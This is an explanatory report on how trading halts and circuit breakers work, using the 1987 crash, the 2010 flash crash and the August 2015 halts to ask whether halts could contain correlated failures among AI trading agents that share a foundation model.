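# Do circuit breakers work when many AI agents share the same underlying model?

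## How trading halts work and what it means for AI agents to share a model

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops or limits activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset threshold. Stock exchanges have used such rules since the late 1980s to interrupt sudden falls in prices, and central bankers are now asking whether something similar could contain AI agents, meaning AI systems that take sequences of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. (AI researchers also use the name "circuit breakers" for an unrelated training method, which disrupts the internal processing that leads a model to produce harmful output.)

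A thousand AI agents could manage the savings of a thousand different people while all running on the same foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and used to build many separate products. If a report of trouble at a large bank led the model to sell shares, all thousand agents would start selling. Prices might then fall past the exchange's threshold, which would stop trading for fifteen minutes. A human trader might use those minutes to call the bank. The agents would return with the same model and the same report, so they would probably keep selling unless something else had happened during the halt.

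In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) warned that agents responding alike to the same prompts or triggers could worsen price swings in a crisis. She asked whether markets need an equivalent of circuit breakers for faulty AI models. She said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The longest record of how halts perform therefore comes from markets where people and simpler programs trade.

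### The four parts of a halt

Every halt has a trigger, a scope, a set of rules for the pause and a reopening. The trigger is the measurement that sets off the halt. *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018) notes that in the United States, trading in all shares stops when the S&P 500 index of large companies falls more than 7 per cent below the previous day's close. The scope is what the halt stops, which may be trading in one share, a whole market or the orders of one firm. During the pause no orders execute, but many exchanges still accept new orders and cancellations, and publish how far selling outweighs buying. The reopening is often an auction, in which the exchange gathers the waiting orders and picks the single price at which the most shares can change hands.

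| Kind of halt | Trigger | Scope | During the pause | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | An index falls by a set percentage | All shares on a market | Nothing trades; orders can build up | Usually an auction in each share |
| Single-stock pause | One share moves too far in a few minutes | That share | The rest of the market trades on | An auction in that share |
| Daily price limit | A price reaches a floor or ceiling set for the day | Trades beyond the limit | Trading continues inside the limit | New limits the next day |
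| Firm-level kill switch | A firm's orders or losses pass a limit, or a person steps in | One firm, system or model | Its orders disappear; everyone else trades on | Someone must deliberately reverse it |

US exchanges added single-stock pauses after a crash in May 2010. *Harmonized circuit breakers* (Subrahmanyam, 2012) describes an early version, in which trading in a large company's share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Daily price limits are much older and are more common in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. A limit leaves the market nominally open, but sellers cannot trade when every willing buyer's price is below the floor.

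Exchange officials can also stop trading at their own discretion, for example when a company is about to publish important news. In *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam distinguishes these stops from price-triggered ones because they depend on an official's judgement rather than a threshold. A firm can set a kill switch to trigger at a threshold or leave the decision to a person, so kill switches don't fit neatly into either category.

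### Why exchanges adopted halts after October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 22.6 per cent. President Reagan appointed a commission to find out why. That commission, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), traced the start of the decline to fairly ordinary bad news: a large trade deficit and a tax proposal that hurt takeover stocks. It blamed the crash itself largely on how a few institutions sold.

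Many of them used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by following a formula to sell more as the market falls. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, puts the sum managed this way at $60–90 billion. On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Other traders could anticipate these sales and sold ahead of them. That pushed prices down further, which triggered more formula-driven selling. Only about 3 per cent of publicly traded US shares changed hands over the four trading days ending on 19 October, yet the market lost about $1 trillion.

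The commission blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Liquidity is the ability to trade a sizeable amount quickly without moving the price much. Each insurer assumed there would be enough of it to carry out its plan, which was reasonable for one insurer selling alone but wrong when they all sold at once.

Halts were supposed to help with this by giving brokers and clearing houses (which settle trades) time to check that everyone could still pay. A pause would also slow panic and let buyers looking for bargains know about the surplus of sell orders. The commission also expected a known halt rule to make traders more careful long before any crash, since a fund that knows the market may close cannot so easily assume it will always be able to sell.

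The commission acknowledged the complaint that a halt locks investors in, but replied that the market had halted anyway, in a disorderly way. Order-processing systems clogged, telephone lines jammed, and individual shares stopped trading at random. This also hurt the futures market. Traders normally kept futures and share prices together by buying futures and selling the matching shares whenever futures became relatively cheap. They could not do this once the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system had stopped working, so the futures market lost badly needed buyers. The commission concluded that any halt had to cover shares, futures and options together.

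The New York Stock Exchange introduced its first market-wide circuit breaker in October 1988, to be triggered by a 250-point fall in the Dow. It was first used on 27 October 1997, when trading paused for half an hour, then resumed, and prices fell far enough to close the market for the day. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000) studied this episode in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*. According to Subrahmanyam's summary, they found that liquidity was scarce the next day too, because traders whose standing orders had expired were reluctant to enter them again. Because this was a single episode with no comparable case without a halt, much of the argument about market-wide halts has rested on theory.

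### The case for a pause and the worry about it

Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, both on the commission's staff, made the best-known theoretical case for halts in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991). Their argument starts from the limits of ordinary orders. Suppose a patient investor thinks a share is worth $100 and sees it trading at $85 in a panic. She can send a market order, which buys at whatever price prevails when it arrives. In a fast market that might be $97, leaving her little reward for the risk. A limit order caps the price she pays, but she cannot make it depend on everything she would like to know, such as how much more stock is about to come up for sale. If the flood of orders is large enough, sensible buyers hold back because they cannot tell what they are agreeing to, and the price falls further without them.

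A pause can repair this. The exchange collects orders, shows the imbalance between buying and selling, and fills the orders together at one price, so buyers learn roughly what is for sale, and at what price, before they commit. A halt also gives investors who have borrowed to buy shares time to find cash. When prices drop, these investors face margin calls, which are demands for more cash, and a broker who doubts that the cash will arrive sells the shares. Greenwald and Stein claim only that properly designed circuit breakers may help in this way.

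The argument assumes that some potential buyers disagree with the sellers. In 1987, many people did not use portfolio insurance and might have bought shares at the lower prices if they had been able to see what was happening. If most potential buyers are agents running on the same model as the sellers, a pause mostly draws attention to the lower prices among agents that do not consider the shares a bargain.

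Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, gave a mathematical model of the classic worry about trading halts, which is that traders who fear being locked in will sell sooner. More of them sell as the price nears the threshold, and their selling pushes the price into it. Economists call this the magnet effect, and many of them blamed it when China abandoned its new circuit breaker after four days in January 2016. In Subrahmanyam's model, traders also move from the main market to a smaller one as a halt approaches, which makes prices calmer in the main market and more volatile in the smaller one. This is an example of volatility spillover, in which a halt shifts volatility to another time, venue or asset.

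For a magnet effect to occur, traders must see the halt coming. Subrahmanyam made this point in the 2012 review, arguing that a rogue algorithm that moves prices without warning leaves them no time to rush to trade before the halt. A shared model might also fail without warning, leaving no time to rush. But if the agents take account of the halt rule, which is public, those with the same model are also likely to try to exit before a halt at much the same moment.

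A more basic objection, which Subrahmanyam credits to the economist Eugene Fama, is that a halt merely delays the fall if shares really are worth less than they were yesterday. This seems right for such a fall, but a halt is useful against selling that better information or a little more cash would have prevented. Regulators seldom know on the day how much of the selling is of that kind. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such selling to a bank run, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to. The paper calls circuit breakers the standard tool against market runs, but also "ill-understood and understudied".

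### What agents have in common when they share a model

In the strict sense, agents share a model when they run on the same foundation model, whoever operates them. The closest form of sharing is identical weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds to an input. Two agents with the same weights can still act differently, since models usually pick their words with some randomness, but this offers rather little protection against shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined teams of small models making rough numerical estimates. Around the average answer to a question, two teammates' errors were almost uncorrelated, as one would expect from independent random draws. But the average answer was itself off, and other models tended to be off on the same questions in the same direction. Averaging repeated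 answers from the same model removes the random scatter but not the common mistake.

Agents may also use different models from the same provider. Such models often have similar training, and the provider can change or withdraw several at once. The market is concentrated enough for this to matter. Kohli cites figures showing that one provider had 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and that three providers had 88 per cent of business spending on model access.

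Training data can overlap even when the providers differ, because all the large companies train on much of the public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this as one reason why the forecasting errors of models from three rival companies correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Similar designs and training on human ratings could also contribute, and nobody has cleanly separated these causes. The evidence on whether sharing a provider matters is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but also that accurate models made similar errors across companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared trading decisions and found no significant effect of a common provider after accounting for the models' capability.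 Buying from a second company may therefore bring less independence than a purchaser expects.

Finally, agents whose models share no weights can still receive the same input. A wealth-management firm might give every client's agent the same standing instructions, or thousands of agents might take their news from one feed. If the feed carries a false story, they can all make mistakes at the same time.

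During a trading halt, the practical difference between these cases is how quickly someone can change what the agents share. A news agency can correct a story within minutes. An operator can rewrite an instruction nearly as fast, if someone has noticed the error. A provider might be able to switch its customers back to an earlier version of a model, though that version may have the same fault. Nobody can undo overlapping training data during a halt.

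All of these can produce correlated failure, in which many agents go wrong in the same way at about the same time. The failures have a common cause, so each agent would have failed even if the others had not existed. In contagion, by contrast, one agent's failure causes another's. The October 1987 crash involved both. The portfolio insurers followed similar formulas, which was a common cause, while other traders reacted to the insurers by selling in anticipation. The two were linked through prices, because each sale lowered the price that everyone else's formulas used as input.

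A trading halt immediately stops agents from reacting to one another through prices, because a market that is not trading produces no new prices. But a fault in the shared model's weights, or a false story in the feed, is still there when the market reopens.

### The effective number of agents

Similarity between agents matters because it affects how much their mistakes cancel out. If a thousand agents make unrelated mistakes, some buy when they should sell, others do the reverse, and most of the error cancels, but less of it cancels when the mistakes are correlated. Statisticians express this loss as an effective number, which is the number of fully independent agents whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated group. Kohli traces the measure to survey research, where a pollster learns less from ten interviews in one household than from one interview in each of ten households.

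The derivation is short. Let there be N agents, let each agent's order vary around its mean with the same variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the orders of two different agents. The variance of the sum of all the orders has N terms of size σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Averaging divides the sum by N, and so divides its variance by N²:

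Variance of the average = σ² [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For n independent agents the variance of the average would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

Effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The table shows this for the thousand agents. Its last column gives the typical size (the standard deviation) of their combined order, counting one agent's typical order as 1.

| Average correlation ρ | Effective number of agents | Typical combined order |
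|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 318 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 707 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.1 would look negligible on a scatter plot, but it makes a thousand agents only about as diversified as ten independent ones. A market that can absorb a combined order of 100 without much trouble would easily handle a thousand independent agents, but a thousand agents with this correlation would typically send it three times what it can handle.

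Adding agents hardly helps. Ross and colleagues show why by splitting the variance of the average into (1 − ρ)σ²/N, which shrinks as the number of agents N grows, and ρσ², which stays the same. For very large N, the total approaches ρσ², the variance that 1/ρ independent agents would have. The effective number of agents therefore approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.1 the limit is ten, and going from a thousand agents to a million adds less than a tenth of an effective agent.

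The effective number measures only how much the group's average varies. Agents that move together can still move in the right direction, since selling may be sensible if the bad news about the bank is true. The correlation may also be higher in a panic than in the quiet period used to measure it. Very different arrangements can also have the same effective number. Ten separate clusters of a hundred identical agents have an effective number of ten, and so do a thousand agents that all resemble each other slightly, with a correlation just under 0.1. In the first arrangement, a kill switch aimed at one faulty model removes a whole cluster and leaves the other nine trading, but the second has no such cluster to target.

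### What has to change during a halt

A common cause can outlast a pause, so a halt should be judged by whether something that matters to the traders or agents changes while activity is stopped. Magnani and Munro tested a version of this with 80 students trading in groups of four. Each student held an asset that would pay 20 points if the round turned out well. If it turned out badly, anyone still holding had to sell, and each sale lowered the price, from 8 points for the first seller to 2 for the last. Each student was therefore tempted to sell before the others, although the group as a whole did best by waiting.

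Every four seconds, the students saw a public signal of which outcome was more likely. The signal was right 67.5 per cent of the time in some sessions and 53 per cent in others, barely better than a coin toss. Some sessions also had a circuit breaker that froze the market for ten seconds when two students tried to sell within three seconds of each other. The freeze was long enough for two more signals to arrive.

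With the good signals, the halt raised the students' earnings by 6.7 percentage points of the best possible total. With the poor signals, it lowered them by 5.6 points, and the first sale came about three seconds earlier than in markets without a halt, which looks like a magnet effect. The evidence for harm is weaker, because in the later rounds the loss shrank to 2.4 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the benefit grew. The halt lasted ten seconds in both cases, so its length cannot explain the difference, but the students could learn more during it when the signals were good.

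Magnani and Munro studied students, and AI agents differ from students in ways that could matter. An agent may need only seconds to process a new fact, so a long pause adds little to its thinking. Nor will a pause calm an agent if it was never frightened. But during a halt, new information can still reach the agent, its operator can change its instructions, and buyers using other models can come forward. A correction published in the seventh minute of the halt would probably affect the thousand agents selling on the report about the bank more than the other fourteen minutes combined.

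## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain the fall. At its lowest, the Dow was down just under 10 per cent on the day. The crash briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016), about as much as the market lost over four days in October 1987. During this "flash crash", trading on the main futures market stopped for five seconds, and prices there began to recover almost as soon as it resumed. People often credit the pause with ending the crash.

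The fullest official account is the joint report released on 1 October 2010 by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. The report drew partly on an early version of *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), so the two are not fully independent evidence.

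### From the sell order to the pause

At 2:32 pm New York time, with prices already volatile and liquidity thinning, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 index that trades only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The group used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

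Tying sales to volume makes sense when high volume means many willing buyers, but volume also rises when the same contracts keep changing hands. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, the algorithm's sales target for the next would be 1,800. If other firms then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, the target would rise to 3,600, even though no new buyers had arrived.

The first buyers of the futures included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling into the share market. The high-frequency traders soon wanted to reduce their holdings, and they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause. They also traded heavily with one another. In the fourteen seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000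 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect.

By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained on the exchange's books, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of CME's parent company, told Congress five days after the crash that stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, had made the last part of the fall steeper (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010).

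| Time | Event | E-mini price (index points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2:45:27 | Several firms start selling | Just under 1070 |
| Within about a second | Their sales push the price down | 1062 |
| Moments later | A stop order sells 150 contracts | 1058.25 |
| Moments later | That sale sets off another stop order for 150 | 1056 |
| 2:45:28 | The pause begins | No trades |
| 2:45:33 | Trading reopens | 1056.75 |
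| Within three minutes | Prices rally | 1097 |

### What five seconds could change

The pause came from a CME safeguard called Stop Logic. When the price reaches the level of a stop order, the software checks the price at which the resulting sale would execute. If that price lies outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points or about 0.6 per cent, the software halts trading. Stop Logic therefore acts before the sale happens, whereas a market-wide halt responds to a fall that has already happened. During the five seconds, traders could change or cancel orders and enter new ones other than market orders. The exchange then reopened trading with the same kind of auction it used each morning.

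Five seconds is a long time for a program that sends orders within milliseconds, though too short for a person to telephone a bank or call a meeting. With no trades there were no new prices, so one stop order could not set off the next. Firms that wanted to buy could place an order without the price dropping again before it arrived, much as Greenwald and Stein had argued about halts in general. The regulators found that during the pause selling pressure eased and buying interest grew.

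The algorithm behind the large sale did not change. After the pause it still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than it had sold before, and it kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose. The recovery therefore came from other traders who were willing to buy. If the pause worked, it was because traders outside the selling, both human and automated, valued the contracts differently.

### Shares kept falling

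Individual shares had no equivalent of Stop Logic across all the exchanges where they traded. They kept falling while futures trading was paused, and some fell for minutes after futures prices started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had a rule that slowed trading in a share after a sharp move. Duffy argued that this made some falls worse because orders went instead to electronic venues with fewer buyers. Duffy was defending a futures exchange and had reason to blame other markets, but the mechanism is a plausible case of volatility spillover.

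Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny. Such prices came from stub quotes, placeholder orders priced so far from the market that the firms posting them do not expect them to be filled. Once the other buy orders had gone, a customer's order to sell at any price could match a stub quote. Many of these sales came from ordinary investors, including some who had placed stop orders to limit their losses.

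The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but CME Group reported that nobody cancelled or disputed any trades in its stock index futures.

The market-wide halt was not triggered. Its first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, which the index did not quite reach, and by that time of day only a 20 per cent fall would have stopped trading. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and introduced price bands for individual shares.

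### Why automated firms withdrew together

Many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had stopped trading. These firms earn a small fraction of a penny on each share, so they depend on high volume and accurate prices, and trading on wrong data can be ruinous. A statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee quotes the regulators' finding that data integrity was the firms' "number one concern". The firms had programmed their systems to stop when data looked questionable or prices moved too far. On 6 May heavy trading was also delaying the market data, so both the delays and the price moves could trigger a stop.

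Staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. They told regulators that they had worried about whether the prices were real, how much they had already lost and whether their systems could handle the volume. They also worried about cancelled trades. Suppose a firm bought a share whose price had collapsed to $10 and sold it elsewhere for $30. If an exchange then cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe a share it did not have. Some staff feared that a catastrophe had occurred that they had not yet heard about.

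Each of these automatic stops was a small circuit breaker that made sense for the firm using it. Together they removed the buyers everyone else was counting on, much like the "illusion of liquidity" that the presidential commission had described after 1987. The firms wrote their own programs and had no shared model, but they applied similar rules to the same prices, often received through the same delayed feeds. That was enough for many of them to stop trading at the same time. Contagion probably contributed too, since each withdrawal made the next sale move the price further, which could push another firm past its limit.

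The firms were only partly like agents sharing a model. Some left the market, but others stayed and offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a few carried on much as before. Each firm that left had its own staff deciding when to return, so the firms could decide differently. By about 3:08 pm most securities were trading at sensible prices again. Copies of one model could share both the rule that made them stop and the judgement about when it was safe to resume. The regulators' interviews show why firms withdrew together, but they don't provide the correlation needed to calculate an effective number of independent firms.

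### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency programs behaved unusually that afternoon, using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They identified intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but kept their holdings small relative to their trading. They called the 16 most active "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". They sorted these accounts by how they had traded on the three days before the crash, so that unusual behaviour on the day could not change an account's group.

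The High Frequency Traders' share of volume dropped from 34.2 per cent to 28.6 per cent on 6 May, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual. But they would not hold many. Their combined net position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. As the price fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The two groups could not have absorbed that without taking on far more risk than they ever did on a normal day. Other traders took most of it, probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

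To see whether the programs had changed how they reacted to prices, the study estimated this relationship second by second:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢΔpₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the group's net holding in second t, Δyₜ is the change in that holding, and Δpₜ₋ᵢ is the price change i seconds earlier, with i running from 0 to 20. The coefficients βᵢ describe how the group buys or sells after prices move, and εₜ is the part of Δyₜ that the equation doesn't explain. The study then allowed every coefficient to take a different value during the crash. The Market Makers' reactions changed. For the High Frequency Traders, only one of the 21 price coefficients changed significantly while prices fell, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5 per cent level. Thirteen minutes of data could be too little to detect a modest shift, but there is little sign that the High Frequency Traders departed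 from their normal behaviour.

Unlike traditional market makers, high-frequency traders normally tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, often just ahead of the move. On the three earlier days they accounted for 34 per cent of the buying that accepted the lowest price on offer, but 58 per cent of it in the last 100 contracts before that price rose. The pattern was similar on 6 May. On this evidence, a kill switch designed to catch malfunctioning programs would not have stopped them, because the damage came from programs working as usual during an unusually large sale.

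### The dispute over causes

The regulators' account begins with the large sale but does not name the seller. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010), an unnamed source told the Associated Press that it was the fund manager Waddell & Reed. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the seller could not have driven prices down, because its orders only waited for buyers and never accepted the prices on offer. Menkveld and Yueshen, two finance researchers, examined the seller's trades and found that about half the orders were market orders, which is strong evidence against Nanex's argument. Risk.net's *HFT quote bombardment blamed for flash crash in May* describes Nanex's own theory that someone had deliberately flooded the market's systems with quotes.

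Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, point instead to a breakdown in arbitrage between futures and shares. While arbitrage works, someone selling futures in Chicago can indirectly reach buyers of shares in New York. Without it, the seller can reach only futures buyers and has to accept much worse prices. They call their evidence "suggestive". If they are right, pausing futures alone has a drawback, because nobody could trade one market against the other during those five seconds. The 1987 commission had wanted halts to cover both markets for largely this reason.

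In April 2015 police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader based in London. US prosecutors and the CFTC accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of trading on them, in order to mislead others (farmdoc daily, 2015). For instance, a large fake sell order can make other traders expect the price to fall. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, which established that the orders were deceptive but not that they caused the crash.

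Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin had already disputed that link in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), blaming market conditions that day combined with the way the large seller carried out its order. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing could have caused the crash, as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. They also warned that nobody can fully reconstruct the market's events, which makes causation very hard to prove, according to WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016). Spoofing could still have made a fragile market slightly worse, and several of these explanations can be true together.

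### Did the pause end the crash?

The timing is the best evidence that the pause stopped the fall. The E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second before the pause, then gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes and did not trade below its pre-pause low again that hour. The explanation is also plausible, because the pause interrupted a chain of stop orders when hardly any buyers were left. Duffy added that futures, which had the safeguard, recovered while individual shares, which lacked it, kept falling.

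That comparison is weaker than it looks. Many shares were harder to trade than the E-mini even in calm markets, and they were harder still to trade because firms had withdrawn and orders were scattered across venues. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 also recovered shortly after the futures did, without a Stop Logic pause of its own. That recovery isn't conclusive either, because arbitrage would tend to pull the fund's price up after the futures.

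Duffy's testimony leaves room for another explanation. He described several firms buying at 1056 and the price starting to rise from there, but did not make clear whether they arrived before the pause or during it. They may simply have found the E-mini cheap. Stop Logic also acts only when a small amount of selling can move the price a long way, which is when a small amount of buying can move it back. Some pauses would therefore come just before a rebound even if they had no effect. To tell whether the pause caused the rebound, one would need to compare it with similar collapses in the same contract without a pause, and there were none on 6 May. The pause very likely stopped that particular run of stop orders, but it is unknown whether prices would otherwise have turned a few seconds later or fallen much further first.

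Later pauses in individual shares allow a better test, because researchers can compare shares that paused with others that did not. Hautsch and Horvath (2017) made this comparison for Nasdaq shares in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*. They found that pauses tended to break short-term price trends and led the firms supplying liquidity to revise their positions, but did not calm the market. Those pauses lasted minutes rather than seconds, so they are an imperfect guide to the E-mini. Still, the results fit a modest reading of the E-mini pause, in which it interrupted the fall and gave buyers a chance to step in but did not calm traders.

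## 24 August 2015: 1,278 trading halts in one day

After the flash crash, US exchanges and regulators set out to give every share an automatic halt. The resulting rule stopped trading 1,278 times on Monday 24 August 2015. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares or bonds and whose own shares trade on an exchange all day. A single market-wide fall caused most of the halts, but the rule treated each security separately.

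### How the rule worked that day

The rule, which traders call limit up-limit down, took effect in April 2013 and gradually replaced the simpler single-stock pauses of 2010. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes the rule as it stood that morning.

Halts depend on a reference price, which starts as the share's opening price on the exchange that lists it. It then changes to the average price of trades over the previous five minutes whenever that average is at least 1 per cent away from the current reference price. If a share opens at $40 and the average falls to $39.70, the reference price stays at $40, but it would move to $39.50 if the average fell that far. A slow decline therefore lowers the reference price too and may never cause a halt.

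Trades had to stay within a band around the reference price. For shares in the main indices and for more heavily traded funds, the band was 10 per cent either way until 9:45 am and 5 per cent for most of the rest of the day. Most other securities had bands twice as wide.

When the lowest asking price falls to the bottom of the band, the share enters a "limit state". Trading can continue at that price but not below it. If, within 15 seconds, buyers take the shares on offer or the sellers withdraw them, trading carries on as before. Otherwise trading stops on every venue for at least five minutes, and the listing exchange then holds an auction to restart it. The same happens in reverse when the highest bid reaches the top of the band.

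This is how the rule might have treated a share that opened at $40 and fell very fast:

| Time | Event | Permitted prices |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30:00 | The share opens at $40 | $36.00 to $44.00 |
| 9:30:20 | The lowest asking price reaches $36 | $36.00 to $44.00 |
| 9:30:35 | Shares at $36 remain unsold and trading stops | No trades |
| 9:35:35 | An auction reopens trading at $34 | $30.60 to $37.40 |
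| 9:35:55 | Buyers return and the highest bid reaches $37.40 | $30.60 to $37.40 |
| 9:36:10 | Nobody has sold to them and trading stops again | No trades |

Suppose the second auction, at 9:41, set a price of $38. The band would then run from $34.20 to $41.80, but at 9:45 it would narrow to between $36.10 and $39.90. A return to $40 could then cause a third halt, so a single fall and recovery could produce three halts, two of them as the price rises.

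### What happened at the open

In December 2015 the SEC's staff published a research note about 24 August, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces its summary. Prices were already falling before the market opened. E-mini futures fell to their own limit, 5 per cent below Friday's close, and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, opened 5.2 per cent down and was 7.8 per cent down by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

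Many other securities fell much further. Roughly 19 per cent of exchange-traded products dropped by at least 20 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent of company shares, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Calls for Enhanced Scrutiny of Exchange-traded Funds (ETFs)*. Selling had surged just as buyers and market makers pulled back. In the opening minutes, the number of fund shares offered or sought near the current price was more than 90 per cent below normal. One financial adviser told InvestmentNews that stop orders meant to trigger after a 15 per cent fall had sold his clients' funds at prices 30 per cent down. Another tried to buy at the low prices, but they recovered before he could enter his orders.

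Funds that halted once often halted again. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, of which 90 had at least one halt. Only 16 of the 90 had a single halt, while 50 had more than four, including one with 11.

Many of the halts interrupted a recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, highlights the SEC staff's finding that 60 per cent of halts came while prices were rising from their lows. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, allowed its reopening auctions to set prices only within a narrow range. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports the staff's view that this slowed the rebound and may have caused further halts. A fund worth $40 that had to reopen near $34 still had most of its recovery ahead of it, and its new price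 band could trigger another halt on the way up.

### Why traders could not price the funds

Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, much as it keeps futures prices in line with share prices. Suppose a fund holds $40 of shares for each fund share, but the fund trades at $39. A firm can buy a fund share for $39 and sell the matching basket of shares for $40. It later gives the fund share to the fund's manager in exchange for the basket it owes. To do this safely, the firm must know what the basket is worth and be able to sell it.

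The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 on 24 August it had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies it lists. The rest could trade on other exchanges, but had not yet had their opening auction on the NYSE. Some shares that had opened were already halted.

Suppose half of the fund's $40 of holdings are trading normally and still worth $20. The other half were worth $20 when they last traded, but the firm thinks they may since have lost up to a fifth of their value, which would leave them at $16. The fund is then worth between $36 and $40, and a cautious firm will bid slightly less than $36. If the fund opened at $40, $36 is also the bottom of its band. Sellers in a hurry will soon lower their asking price that far, and trading in the fund can stop even though nobody believes it is worth less than $36.

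WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) reports that the company's fund of Japanese shares traded in an orderly way that morning, although the Tokyo market was closed, because traders had clear closing prices to start from. Some funds holding US shares did worse because repeated halts left traders unable to agree what those shares were worth. WisdomTree sells funds and had a motive to blame the halts, but the comparison makes sense, because an old price that everyone accepts is much easier to work from than one that may jump at any moment.

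Missing prices cannot be the whole explanation. QQQ, a large fund that holds only Nasdaq shares, also fell far below the value of its holdings, even though Nasdaq opened all its shares on time. Funds with the same holdings also behaved very differently. SPY, VOO and IVV all track the S&P 500, but SPY and VOO stayed fairly close to the futures price, while IVV fell well below it and halted twice. Between those two halts, IVV's spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, was more than 250 times its usual size. The spreads of the other two were about six times wider than usual.

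All three funds faced the same uncertainty about their holdings, so the difference must have come from trading in IVV itself. Perhaps fewer firms were ready to buy it at the open. The first halt may then have driven more of them away, or IVV may have been in worse trouble from the start, but we can't tell which from the timing alone.

### What a pause does to a single share

Hautsch and Horvath studied 195 Nasdaq pauses between June 2010 and June 2014. They compared these with 1,755 times the same shares had moved more than 5 per cent in five minutes between January 2009 and May 2010, before the pauses existed.

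Their method, known as difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels:

Effect at time t = (Pₜ − P₀) − (Cₜ − C₀)

P is a measure, such as volatility, taken around a pause. C is the same measure around an earlier price move without a pause, and time 0 is an hour before the pause or move. If volatility rose by 200 points around a pause and by 80 points around a similar earlier move, the estimated effect of the pause would be 120 points.

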